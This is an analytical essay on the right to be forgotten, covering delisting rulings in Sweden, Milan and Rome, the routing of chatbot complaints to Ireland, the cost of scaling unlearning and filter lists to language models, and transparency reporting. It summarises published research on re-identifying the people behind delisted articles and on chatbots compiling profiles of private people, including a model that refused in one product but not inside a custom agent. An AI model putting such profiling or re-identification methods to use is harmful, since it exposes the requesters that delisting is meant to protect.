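Notifying publishers of a delisting can give them a chance to object. When Google did so in the summer of 2014, British journalists promptly wrote about the notices. The Guardian complained about several delistings, and Google restored the links within days. At the BBC, Robert Peston learned that Google had delisted his blog post about Stan O'Neal, a former head of the bank Merrill Lynch. The request came from someone who had commented on the post, though many people assumed it came from O'Neal. The post still appeared in searches for O'Neal's name.

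The notices corrected some mistakes, but they also drew new attention to stories that Google had just made less visible at someone's request, and they cast suspicion on a man who had made no such request.

In March 2020 Sweden's data protection authority fined Google 75 million kronor, then about €7 million, partly for failing to carry out two delistings properly after the authority had ordered them. The authority also found that Google had no legal basis for telling site owners which link it had removed. An owner could often work out who had made the request, and could move the page to a new address, where Google would show it again for the same name. Google's request form warned people that it might notify the site, and the authority thought the warning could deter them from applying. In November 2020 an administrative court in Stockholm upheld most of the decision but reduced the fine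 to 52 million kronor.

The EDPB's factsheet for search engines now advises that, as a general rule, they need not contact the webmaster about a delisting. This protects requesters but removes the easiest check on mistakes. The Article 29 Working Party had accepted that a search engine might contact a publisher before deciding a particularly difficult case. That seems right for a disputed report of professional misconduct, where the publisher may hold evidence the reviewer needs. It would be pointless when the request concerns a home address. Leaving the requester's name out of the inquiry would protect their identity only if the article mentions many people.

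A chatbot provider can consult the publisher of a page that the model retrieved, but if a statement came from the model's weights, the provider may not know which publisher to ask.

### The Milan order

On 6 October 2026, news broke that the Milan court had ruled for members of Algopolio, a digital rights association, in a collective action against Google's American, Irish and Italian companies. The ruling addressed how Google handles delisting requests rather than the outcome of any one request. Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) reports that the decision rests on Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR and that the judges accepted Italian jurisdiction.

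The court ordered Google to make two changes by 15 November. Google must let requesters attach documents that support their case, and when it refuses a request, it must give the person understandable reasons specific to their situation. Google owes €20,000 for each day of delay, according to D'Enrico (2026), in *Diritto all’oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*.

Reports of the court's reasoning are less detailed. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* cites the Italian news agency ANSA as reporting that Google's "overly standardised, automated responses" did not comply with the two articles. The ANSA dispatches reprinted in Dagospia's *Momenti di oblio* (2026) don't contain that finding. They quote one of the claimants' lawyers, who understood the court to require individualised, non-automated procedures. Google replied that dedicated teams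 carefully examine every case, and said it would appeal.

Both sides could be right. Google's researchers wrote in 2019 that people made every decision, but a person can decide a case and then send a stock reply. A requester who receives a stock refusal can't tell whether the reviewer considered the case carefully, and will find it hard to know what to argue before the data protection authority. Google's reviewers did receive documents in some cases, including the businessman's forged acquittal papers, so the order presumably concerns how easily ordinary users can submit them. Easier submission will give reviewers more documents to read and more forgeries to detect.

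What Google did when the deadline passed is not publicly known. On 30 November, Coraggio (2026) discussed the order in *Puoi davvero cancellare il tuo passato da Internet?* without mentioning compliance, a penalty or the appeal. If Google had changed nothing and no court had suspended the order, it would have owed €400,000 by 5 December, a weak incentive for a company of its size.

Coraggio adds that the Milan decision matters for AI too. It doesn't bind any chatbot provider, but Articles 17 and 21 apply to all controllers. A court that followed the decision would probably find OpenAI's template answer to Holmen inadequate. OpenAI's form already asks for detailed reasons, so one could reasonably expect the company to give some in return.

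### Why chatbot complaints go to Ireland

Someone whose delisting request fails can usually get a decision from the data protection authority in their own country. Google has maintained that its American company makes the delisting decisions. It therefore has no main establishment in the EU for this purpose, and each national authority can decide its own residents' complaints. This is why the Swedish authority was able to fine Google.

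Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with a main establishment in the EU has one lead authority for its cross-border cases. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. From then on, other authorities had to pass their OpenAI cases to the Irish commission.

The Italian authority kept one case, the formal proceedings it had opened against OpenAI in January 2024. In November it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in Italian media. The authority alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without a legal basis, failed to report a data breach and failed to check users' ages. The case did not concern anyone's request for suppression. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision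 because the authority no longer had the power to make it.

The authority had argued that the one-stop shop did not cover violations completed before February 2024, and had forwarded to Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that when a company establishes itself in the EU during an investigation, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already issued its final decision. If competence depended on whether a violation had ended, a court would have to examine the violation to determine who had the power to examine it. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the judge also noted that the other authorities with open investigations had all sent their files to Ireland.

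The judge upheld OpenAI's appeal on one of its ten grounds and didn't need to decide the others, so nobody has ruled on whether the training was lawful. That question is now for Ireland to decide.

A complaint about a chatbot answer follows the same procedure. The person files it with the authority in their own country, which passes it to the Irish commission. The commission investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities can't agree, the EDPB decides. If the complaint fails, the person's home authority issues the rejection, so that the person can challenge it in a court in their own country.

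This procedure can produce a decision that applies throughout the EU, but it has been slow. noyb's complaints for Schrems and Holmen have led to no known decision. The complaint about OpenAI's training data, filed in the Netherlands, ended in a settlement after 19 months, without a ruling. According to PPC Land, critics have long faulted the Irish commission for slow enforcement against large technology companies. From April 2027, when the Schrems complaint will be almost three years old, new EU rules will generally give lead authorities 15 months for a cross-border investigation, with up to 12 more for complex ones.

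The EDPB counts more than 500 final decisions on erasure in its register of one-stop-shop cases, more than on any other topic. But that is only roughly 65 a year for all of Europe since 2018, and the decisions cover every kind of company, so few can have involved the balancing that a chatbot request requires.

#### Ways around the wait

Under the GDPR, the home authority can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, but it must inform the lead authority, which then has three weeks to decide whether to take the case itself. Holmen's complaint arguably qualifies, since a false story about a private man from Trondheim harms him mainly in Norway. If Ireland left such cases to the home authorities, they could do the work that depends on local knowledge while Ireland handled the general questions about training. The home authority can also order urgent measures for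 up to three months, and a false claim that someone committed murder would be a good reason to use that power.

The GDPR also lets people sue a controller where they live, even though the one-stop shop limits what regulators may do. The publishers in Munich won their injunction against the AI Overviews less than four months after first writing to Google, but they had lawyers and a business to protect. Most people who file a request have neither, and the risk of paying the other side's costs would put many of them off.

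ADVANT Nctm points out that any national authority may act against a provider without an EU establishment, and several may do so at once. In theory this leaves requesters better off, because their own regulator can decide, but that regulator may have trouble enforcing its decision against a company with no office or assets in Europe.

### Other ways to decide

Four arrangements seem realistic for chatbots. The table compares how they would probably perform on disputed requests, where the public interest is at stake:

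| Who decides | Speed | Consistency | Hearing both sides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own reviewers | Days | Fair within one company, poor between companies | Requester only | Low, and the company pays |
| Regulator-run desk | Weeks or months | Good within one country | Possible, if the law requires it | High, for taxpayers or through a levy |
| Independent dispute body | About three months | Uneven, because there are several bodies | Good | A fee per case, mostly for the company |
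| Panel shared by providers | Weeks | Best | Good, if its rules require it | High per case, but for few cases |

Few processes are faster than in-house review. Google's median review time was six days, and someone whose home address appears in a chatbot's answers can't wait for a hearing. But two companies can reach opposite decisions on the same facts, and the requester has to persuade each separately.

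A desk run by a regulator would answer the objection about private judges most directly. It could publish its decisions, and one order could bind every provider in the country. But a public authority would then decide what people may read about politicians, including those who set its budget. This drawback is serious enough that courts would have to supervise the desk closely. Limited capacity is another drawback. PPC Land reports that Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, partly because its procedure still requires defendants to submit paper originals. Fines are only one outcome of a case, but an authority working this way could not take over thousands of urgent requests.

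The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers a model for the independent body. Article 21 lets users of social networks and other platforms take a moderation dispute to a private body certified by a national regulator. That body must normally decide within 90 days of receiving the complaint, or up to 180 days if the dispute is very complex. Users pay little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, and a user who loses doesn't normally have to cover the platform's costs.

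The best feature of the Article 21 scheme is that both the person who reported a post and the person who wrote it can challenge the platform's decision to keep or remove it. Delisting has never had anything like this. But the decisions of the certified bodies that hear these challenges don't bind the platform. The complainant also chooses which body hears the case, so one with a reputation for favouring complainants could attract more business. Article 21 does not cover search engines' delisting decisions, and it doesn't fit a chatbot's answers well either, because no user posted them. Lawmakers would have to extend the scheme or write a new one.

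A shared panel would decide once for all participating providers. Ana Ruiz would file a single appeal over the 1998 auction instead of arguing with each chatbot company. Disputes over internet domain names already work roughly this way. Trademark owners file with an approved organisation such as the World Intellectual Property Organization, the holder of the name has 20 days to respond, and an independent panellist decides from the documents. A simple case costs $1,500. At that price, sending 2% of Google's annual requests to a panel would cost about $9.3 million. Large providers could easily afford this, but small ones would need a discount.

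A wrong decision by a shared panel would also hide a fact everywhere at once, whereas at present, if one company wrongly suppresses a fact, a reader can still find it through another. The panel would also hold a list of sensitive facts about everyone who had appealed. It should therefore take only disputed cases and reconsider them when circumstances change, for instance if the requester runs for office.

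The most promising arrangement is for the company's reviewers to make the first decision, with written reasons of the kind the Milan court demanded, and for a shared panel to have the power to overrule them. Cases about home addresses or invented crimes would never need to reach the panel, and both sides could still go to court. In cases about old convictions or professional misconduct, the panel could invite the publisher of any page the chatbot relied on to take part. If the statement came from the model's weights and no publisher is known, the panel could appoint someone to argue for the readers, who have had no representative in most delisting cases since 2014.

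## Whether handling requests one by one can scale to language models

A shared panel would see only the most disputed requests. Somebody would still have to decide the rest, carry out the successful ones and keep the information suppressed. Deciding requests is nearly all of the work in search, but with a language model, carrying out the decisions and keeping them in force can take far more work than it does in search.

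### Deciding, carrying out and keeping in force

Around 2015, between fifty and a hundred people at Google worked full time on delisting requests, according to *Freedom of expression and 'right to be forgotten' cases in the Netherlands* (2025). Each decision to delist a page requires little further work, because the entry in Google's delisting list stays effective even when the company changes its index or ranking. Someone has to act again only if the page moves to a new address.

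A single delisting request could be enough for most people because Google dominates search. Bing receives requests to delist about a tenth as many URLs as Google does. Someone worried about chatbots may have to write to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several smaller companies. Each company has to assess the request separately, as OpenAI already does case by case.

Carrying out a decision still takes fairly little work if the provider uses a filter, although someone has to describe the person and the fact. Unlearning takes more preparation, because the provider first has to test what each model has learned about the person, as Staufer did.

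Keeping the decision in force can be even harder. Xu and colleagues divide a removal into seven stages, ending with maintenance. They warn that information can survive in search indexes, caches and the long-term memories of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks). It can return after the provider has changed the model. If a chatbot saved a note about Ana Ruiz's auction in March, it could repeat the story to the same user in June.

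### One month of requests

This hypothetical example uses Google's figures for the number of URLs and the share of requests granted, but the other numbers are invented. It treats each of the 47,000 URLs a month that Google received during most of its five-year study as one fact that somebody wants suppressed. Everyone writes to five chatbot providers, and each provider grants 44.5% of the requests, as Google did. Each provider has three models in service and replaces each of them twice within a year, so it has to handle three versions of each model.

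decisions = requests × providers

weight changes = granted requests × models in service × versions of each model

For a single month of requests, the first formula gives 47,000 × 5 = 235,000 decisions, of which about 104,600 go in the requester's favour. The second gives 104,600 × 3 × 3, or about 941,000 weight changes.

| | Delisting by Google | Filter lists at five providers | Unlearning at five providers |
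|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 47,000 | 235,000 | 235,000 |
| Measures taken at first | 20,900 | 104,600 | 313,700 |
| Measures repeated within a year | 0 | 0 | 627,500 |

If the providers accepted one another's decisions, the 235,000 would fall back to 47,000. This would not reduce the number of weight changes.

In practice, nobody would make 941,000 separate changes. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on handling successive unlearning requests, calls updating a model for each request impractical and assumes that providers collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. The GDPR's usual one-month deadline suggests monthly rounds, or 180 a year if the five providers each have three models. But each round would have to remove about 20,900 facts without undoing earlier removals. Google delisted about 1.4 million URLs in its first five years, and a provider with a similar record would have to remove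 1.4 million facts from every new model. If it trains the new model from scratch, it can instead filter out the training texts that contain those facts, but it will miss some of those texts.

A provider can keep its filter list when it changes models, because the filter works on text regardless of which model wrote it. The provider still has to test the filter on each new model, which may word things differently. Testing 20,900 facts at the 300 answers per statement calculated earlier would take almost 6.3 million answers per model. A program can generate and check them, so the provider could afford this.

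### Removing many people from one model

The experiments on removing a single person, or one group of people, gave mixed results. Successive requests add another problem, because each change to the weights can further damage the model or undo an earlier removal. If a model lost 3% of its ability at each step, it would keep only 54% after 20 steps (0.97²⁰). *SoK* points out that real users would send far more than 20 requests, and that the loss per step is often much greater than 3%.

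Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test so far in *FIT to Forget*. They used GPT-4o to write 600 invented items containing personal information, copyrighted text or harmful content. They trained models on all the items, then tried to make them forget up to 300, one request after another. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model without the items to be forgotten.

Their score for forgetting is

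max(0, 1 − |*F* / *F*₀ − 1|),

where *F* measures how well the unlearned model reproduces the forgotten items and *F*₀ how well the comparison model does. If *F* is 0.25 and *F*₀ is 0.20, the score is 0.75. A perfect 1 means that the two models do equally well, so a model that forgets too much also loses points. The score for retained items works in the same way. The results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, after 300 requests, include:

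| Method | Forgotten items | Retained items | General knowledge test | School mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| ALKN, designed for repeated requests | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| FIT, the team's own method | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

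Gradient ascent had ruined the model by the first measurement, after 60 requests. The model's final score on the general knowledge test was about what guessing among the four possible answers would achieve. FIT did much better. It skips the parts of a request that repeat earlier ones, chooses a harsher or milder method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. On a larger model, Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, FIT scored 0.89 and 0.78, but the model's mathematics score fell from 84.8% to 74.3%.

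Making 300 removals no longer necessarily ruins a language model. But at 47,000 URLs a month, Google would delist 300 URLs in about ten and a half hours.

In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) made a small Llama model forget 20 real celebrities in five requests of four people each. They measured its remaining ability with questions about 180 other celebrities and about the world, on which it originally scored 0.50. With gradient ascent, the score fell to 0.004 after the fourth request, then recovered to 0.37 after the fifth. It would be hard for a provider to run a service on a model that unstable.

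To protect earlier removals, the proposed remedy follows each request by recording the main patterns of activity that the forgotten texts produce in each layer. Later requests may change a layer's weights only by an amount Δ*W* for which Δ*W* · *x* = 0 for every recorded pattern *x*, so the layer's response to those patterns stays the same. With this restriction, gradient ascent ended at 0.49.

However, every protected pattern leaves less room for later requests. The experiments allowed up to 256 patterns per request and layer. At that rate, a layer with 2,048 inputs could be full after eight requests, after which the method could no longer change it. Protecting fewer patterns saves room but makes earlier removals less secure.

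The two teams also got very different results with the same methods. ALKN and a similar method, O³, held up moderately well over 300 requests in the *FIT to Forget* test. In the test on real celebrities, they left the model with scores of 0.16 and 0.06 after only five requests. A provider therefore can't rely on published rankings and would have to test each method on its own models.

Methods that preserve more ability may also forget less. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports results for four successive requests to forget news articles. One method made the model lose 37% of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. A modified version reduced this loss to 3%, but its forgetting score fell by 28% over the four requests.

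The provider can avoid this build-up by returning to the original model after each request and removing everything requested so far at once. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that this preserved image generators much better but required a prohibitive amount of computation. With 300 requests, the provider would carry out 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 removals instead of 300. Handling requests in monthly rounds would reduce the repetition, but each round would still be larger than the last.

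These models are all much smaller than the leading chatbots. A larger model may have room for more removals, but no published test comes near the number a large provider would need.

### A block list of a hundred thousand names

A filter list can hold any number of entries without damaging the model's weights, but a long list of names would disrupt ordinary answers. Bertram and colleagues counted about 6,800 new requesters a month. If 44.5% of them succeeded, the list would reach 100,000 names in less than three years.

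Suppose that each name on the list belongs to 40 people, as in the example of Ana Ruiz, and that all of them live in the EU. The list would then cover 4 million people, or about 0.9% of the EU's 450 million. A chatbot would fail on about one in 110 questions about a random European. Answers with many names would suffer more. For a school class of 30 pupils, the chance that at least one name is on the list is

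1 − (1 − 0.009)³⁰ ≈ 24%.

Nearly a quarter of teachers who asked for help with a class list would get an error. People working with conference programmes, film credits or bibliographies would have the same problem. Journalists found six blocked names in ChatGPT within days, and if 100,000 names were blocked, everyone would run into them.

A filter that reads the context would avoid most of these errors, but it can't compare every answer with 100,000 descriptions. It would first have to spot the names in an answer and then fetch their descriptions. It could still miss some names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) shows that language models sometimes fail to recognise a name when the text is ambiguous, such as when "Florence" could be a woman or a city.

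Some researchers build such lists without changing the model's weights. Belieni and colleagues describe CURaTE, which stores past requests and refuses questions that resemble them, so new requests don't harm the model.

### Five billion copyright requests

Google already handles copyright removal requests on a much larger scale. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that copyright holders asked Google Search to remove over five billion URLs in 2025, nearly 10,000 a minute. That is more than 5,000 times the 2026 rate of delisting requests. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of the URLs.

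People can't review URLs at that speed. Google discloses little about how it processes them, but TorrentFreak assumes that an algorithm approves removals unless something is clearly wrong. The outcomes in 2025 were:

| Outcome | Share of URLs |
|---|---|
| Removed | 54% |
| Not in Google's index | 35% |
| Already reported | 8% |
| No action | 3% |

Google blacklists URLs that it hasn't indexed so that they won't appear in search results later. People who file privacy requests would also benefit from this when a story about them appears at a new address.

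Besides speed, automation brought mistakes and many unnecessary reports. Copyright holders mistakenly report Wikipedia entries, New York Times articles, dictionaries and government websites. Google usually catches these errors when the site is well known, but errors about obscure sites are more likely to get through. If 1% of the 2.7 billion removals in 2025 were wrong, 27 million URLs disappeared from search by mistake.

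Privacy requests are harder to automate than copyright complaints. A copyright complaint usually concerns a copy of a particular work, and many complaints concern the same few pirate sites. A program can check both and consider the sender's record. But 35% of the people who write to Google about privacy submit a single URL, and the page often comes from a little-known local source. A system that protects only well-known sites would probably grant too readily a dentist's request to hide the one local report of a malpractice ruling.

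When copyright holders automated their takedown notices, some platforms automated their decisions in response. An AI agent could likewise file a privacy request with every provider in minutes, and a reputation agency could do this for thousands of clients. Providers would then have a strong reason to automate their decisions too.

### Whether a model could sort the requests

*Oblivion* (2015) describes an early system that automated part of the work of handling delisting requests. It checked whether a page was about the requester and left the courts to decide whether the law required delisting. The paper suggests that software could also make some of these legal decisions if courts and regulators agreed on guidelines.

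No published test seems to compare a language model's decisions with those of human reviewers on real delisting requests. Outsiders would struggle to run one, because Google doesn't publish the requests. Related tests give some idea of what to expect:

- In *Safety Compliance* (2025), models had to classify cases as complying with the GDPR or not. The best was right 77% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.
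- *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) used a model to clear uncontroversial answers to legal questions, so that lawyers had to check only the rest. This saved up to 50% of review time on a company's own data and up to 30% on a public collection.
- In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded legal exam papers written by AI models. It gave higher marks than the human examiners and overlooked many of the weaknesses they found.

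At 77% accuracy, a model handling 47,000 URLs a month would make almost 11,000 wrong decisions. Today's models are much more capable than those in the tests, so they would probably make fewer. But some mistakes come from missing information, and even an excellent model can't always tell from a request alone that a document is forged, as the businessman's acquittal papers were.

A model could safely help people fill in the form. Google rejected about a quarter of requests because of errors such as a wrong address, and a model could point these out before the person submits it.

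The model could also grant the clearest requests. Google delists nearly all home addresses and sensitive details, and refuses nearly all requests about political content. Leaving aside pages that don't name the requester, these categories make up about 17% of the correctly filed URLs. The model would still have to recognise them, and the rest would need closer attention.

Automatically granting requests to suppress home addresses seems acceptable, because a mistake rarely does the public much harm and the provider can reverse it. Automatically refusing requests is riskier, and would also invite the criticism that led to the Milan order unless the model gave reasons specific to the person's case. A sensible system would therefore let the model grant the clearest requests and prepare the rest for a human to decide.

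### How ordinary organisations cope

Google has handled delisting requests for twelve years, but most organisations have almost no experience with erasure requests. The EDPB's 2025 survey found that most of the 764 organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and that about 70% received fewer than ten a year.

Seventeen authorities found organisations with no procedure for these requests, or with one that was incomplete or out of date. Large organisations generally did better than small ones, and private companies better than public bodies. Some organisations couldn't find all the data they held on a person, and one assumed that emails didn't count. Others let people close an account but kept the data, and believed they had complied.

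Some organisations that misused the exceptions applied them automatically, without looking at the individual case. Some online publishers cited freedom of expression when refusing requests but had no record of weighing it against the person's privacy. A few organisations could not tell the authorities how many requests they had rejected.

A chatbot provider that relies on unlearning would have to repeat its removals whenever it releases a new model. Organisations face a similar problem with back-ups. The EDPB accepts that they may have good reasons not to edit a back-up, but in that case they should keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again if they restore the data. Many organisations had no procedure for this.

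The survey may make organisations look better than they are. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and heard from fewer than a tenth. They suspect that some didn't reply because they had no procedure. The survey also covered ordinary records, such as customer files. To handle a request, a small company that runs a downloaded model on its website would need to test what the model has learned about the person and weigh that against the public interest. It would perhaps do this once every few years. It will probably pass the request to the model's developer, who can't change the company's copy.

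### What requests can't reach

The clearest gap is downloaded copies of a model, which the developer can't correct. Xu and colleagues note that information may remain in a model even after an outside party confirms its removal.

Requests also don't help people who never find out what a chatbot writes about them. If a neighbour had asked ChatGPT about Holmen but Holmen himself had not, he might never have known about the murder story. The people who could be harmed most may be the least likely to check, for instance because they don't use chatbots or don't know they can object.

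Deleting the source is not always enough either. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined incidents in which AI search tools exposed people's information. The tools often still showed profiles, some with phone numbers, after the original posts were gone.

### Protecting private people by default

A provider could instead protect everyone by default, for example by having its chatbot decline to compile profiles of private individuals. The provider would have to train and test each new model on the rule, but the work wouldn't grow with the number of people it protects.

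Many chatbots do not seem to have had such a default. Chen and colleagues asked several of them to profile 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, starting from only a name and an employer. They recorded how often each model declined:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% |

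The refusals without web search may have had little to do with privacy. The models probably had too little information about the people, since almost everything they wrote was wrong when they did answer. With web search, 71% of GPT-4o's claims were correct. These results also suggest that unlearning would do little for most private people, since a chatbot gets its facts about them mainly from web search.

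Unlike the other services, Google's Deep Research, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every time. But when Chen and colleagues put the same model into their own agent, which splits the work into many small steps, the model refused only 3% of the time. It collected about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. Human experts found about 15 in 18 minutes. So a provider can make a product decline such requests, but the protection may not extend to other software that uses the same model.

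The models in this test are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more careful. Researchers also publish a lot about their own work, and a chatbot has less reason to refuse a question about someone's publications than one about a stranger's address. The results therefore don't show that the models would have helped a stalker.

A default needs a workable definition of a private individual, which is hard to find for people like the dentist, whose only public role is their work. Basing the rule on the type of information is easier. A chatbot that withheld home addresses, contact details and sensitive information by default would usually reach the same result as one of Google's reviewers. It would need exceptions, such as for business addresses or for illnesses that people have written about publicly. A default that hid professional information, which Google usually refuses to delist, would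 suppress far too much.

The rule should also cover combinations of facts. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who found it more invasive when an AI system combined scattered facts about someone than when it found a single detail. They disagreed about whether looking through public information invaded privacy at all. A chatbot could say where someone works but decline to combine their employer, gym, children's school and daily route. It would have to track the whole conversation, since a user could ask for these one at a time.

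Defaults would spare reviewers many easy requests, but not those about old convictions, professional misconduct or debts. Ana Ruiz would still have to ask providers to suppress the auction, because a default that hid every forced sale would also hide the forced sale of a finance minister's property.

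## What is disclosed about suppression, and who can check it

Outsiders learn about most suppression only from what the company publishes. For delisting, the main source is Google's online transparency report, which gives figures on requests and decisions. The report became much more detailed over its first four years, partly because of outside pressure.

### How Google's reporting grew

Google began in 2014 with the number of URLs people had submitted, the numbers delisted and kept, and a few anonymised cases.

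In May 2015, 80 academics published an open letter asking Google to disclose more about how it decides delisting requests. Ellen Goodman, who organised the letter with Julia Powles, wrote on the website of the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law that Google had received more than 250,000 requests but had revealed its reasoning in only about 40 cases, and that nobody outside the company could tell whether those were typical. The academics wanted to know what kinds of information Google usually delists and usually keeps, in what proportions and in which countries. They did not ask for anyone's name. One signatory writes in the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Open letter to Google from 80 internet scholars* (2015) that the signatories disagreed about the *Google Spain* judgment but all wanted to see how Google was applying it.

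Goodman also explained why other sources couldn't fill the gap. Data protection authorities hear only from people whose requests Google has refused, so their published decisions are probably unusual cases. Forget.me, a company that files requests for people, reported that Google cited the requester's professional activity in 26% of its refusals. That figure means little without the total number of requests about professional activity and the share of them that failed.

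Two months later, more data came out, apparently by accident. Sylvia Tippmann, who was working on a way to improve the handling of requests, found the figures in the report's source code, according to Online Journalism Blog's *How one journalist found hidden code in a Google report*. The Guardian and the German newsroom Correctiv ran the story. *This is the group that most wants to be forgotten by Google* (Davidson, 2015) reports that over 95% of some 220,000 requests came from ordinary people rather than criminals, politicians or public figures. Google had granted nearly half of the requests about private matters and less than a quarter of those about political and public figures, according to CIO's *Most Google de-listing requests are from everyday folk, leaked data shows*.

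Google confirmed that the data were genuine but said they came from a test, which it stopped because the data weren't reliable enough to publish. The share for private individuals is lower in Google's later figures, at 84.3%, but those figures count URLs instead of requests and cover a later period. Without Google's definitions, nobody can work out how much of the difference is real.

Utrecht University's *Google accidentally reveals data on 'right to be forgotten' requests* quotes the legal scholar Stefan Kulk, who said Google was becoming almost like a court or a government without the usual checks on its power. He added that because outsiders knew so little about the cases, Google could exaggerate the problem or play it down.

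In 2018 Google met much of the academics' demand. Its *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report* announced breakdowns by type of requester, type of website and page content, with a quarterly delisting rate for each kind of content. The new data went back to January 2016, when the labelling began. Google also released a draft study of the first three years of requests, a forerunner of the five-year study.

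### What is still missing from the report

As of June 2025, Google still published these breakdowns, along with a few anonymised cases and some common reasons for refusing requests, such as duplicate URLs, technical problems or a strong public interest.

It does not publish the decisions themselves, so an outsider can't check whether a page labelled "professional wrongdoing" is really about that. It also does not report how often two reviewers would reach the same decision on a request, or how often an authority or a court overturns a decision.

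In the second half of 2025, Microsoft delisted from Bing 69% of the URLs submitted in requests from Norway. In the next six months it delisted 19%, although the number of requests hardly changed. Microsoft breaks its figures down only by country, so readers can't tell whether its reviewers became stricter or one person submitted several hundred URLs that clearly didn't qualify.

Even the totals need checking. Google explains its corrections of past counts, but Microsoft doesn't explain the drop in its cumulative URL total. Adding the first half of 2026 to Microsoft's earlier totals gives almost exactly the number of requests it now reports, but about 106,000 more URLs. Google's current report states that 1% of requesters accounted for about 20% of URLs, or 1.4 million, as of January 2018. That implies seven million URLs in all, more than twice as many as the five-year study had counted by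 May 2019. Google has probably updated the number without changing the date.

### Why a public list would defeat the purpose

Publishing Google's decisions would be the simplest way to let everyone check them, but a public list showing that Google had hidden page A from searches for Ana Ruiz would lead readers to the auction notice.

A list without names can have the same effect. Several British news organisations republished links to their own delisted articles after Google notified them. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (2016), Xue, Magno and colleagues collected 283 of these links, more than half from the BBC, and tried to work out who had made the requests. The articles contained 2.1 names on average, so there were few candidates. For each name, the team searched Google's British site for the name together with the article's title. Titles are so specific that such a search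 normally returns the article first, so if it was missing for one of the names, that person was the requester. The method identified 80 people behind 103 of the articles. In the other cases, the article probably didn't name the requester.

The same method can find delisted articles that do not appear on any list. The team searched the website of the Spanish newspaper El Mundo for 37 words related to crime and investigations, and collected 85,123 articles. They narrowed these to 4,164 articles, which gave 6,410 pairs of an article and a name. They searched Google for each pair, found two delisted articles, and identified the people who had requested the delisting. They did not publish the names, and they alerted Google.

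The team found only two articles, but it used a narrow selection and modest means. They estimated that an attacker who could get around Google's limits on automated searches might find 30% to 40% of the delisted news pages in the EU. They based this estimate on their success with 103 of 283 British articles, but delisted pages in other countries may name people less often. The only effective defence they saw was to hide an article from every search, which many people would regard as censorship.

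Republishing the links didn't usually attract attention to the requesters. The team compared how often people searched for or tweeted each name in the 60 days before and after republication. Google had usable search data for only 22 of the 80 people, and interest rose for 10 and fell for 12. On Twitter it rose for 20 and fell for 24. Interest in a few names rose sharply, in one case 31-fold, though this could be chance. The news organisations had published the links without naming the requesters, and the team thought naming them might have had a much stronger effect.

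Xue and colleagues concluded that Google was already fairly transparent, and warned that more detail about its decisions could help attackers. This conflicts with the open letter less than it seems to, because the academics asked for totals by category. An attacker gains little from learning that people often want crime reports delisted, but would gain far more from a specific explanation of each case.

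#### The Lumen fine

In May 2022, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined Google €10 million for disclosing too much. The fine followed complaints from two people, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. Google had been forwarding removal requests to Lumen, a database that collects such requests and makes them available. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center started Lumen in 2002.

AEPD (2022) explains that Google sent Lumen each person's identity, email address, reasons and the URL they complained about. People who used the forms could not object to this, and Google's privacy policy didn't mention it. The authority found that Google had no legal basis for the practice, and that sending a whole request to another public database defeated the purpose of erasure. It ordered Google to change its practice, delete the data and urge Lumen to delete it too. CPO Magazine reports that Lumen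 complied and that Google was reconsidering what it shares.

The decision doesn't prevent a company from publishing totals, but the AEPD's second finding affects how far readers can rely on them. Google's forms led people through a series of options, and only one form mentioned European privacy law. Someone with a data protection complaint could easily choose another form, and Google would then decide the request under its own content policies. Such a request might never appear in the delisting statistics.

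### What chatbot makers publish

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft do not seem to publish how many people ask to have a chatbot's statements about them suppressed or corrected, or how often the companies agree.

OpenAI comes closest to disclosing suppression. It publishes worldwide counts of deletion and correction requests, but doesn't separate requests about ChatGPT's answers from those about account data. It fulfilled nearly 99% of the correction requests at least in part, so few can have been like Schrems's request to correct his date of birth, which the company told him it couldn't do.

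OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has figures on government demands for user data and on child safety, but no count of requests about model answers. It also links to reports under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that OpenAI received no orders from national authorities under that law in 2025. The data tables sort users' notices by the violation alleged, even if OpenAI later acted on a different ground. They also cover a developer forum and a catalogue of custom chatbots, so a privacy notice could concern something other than a ChatGPT answer.

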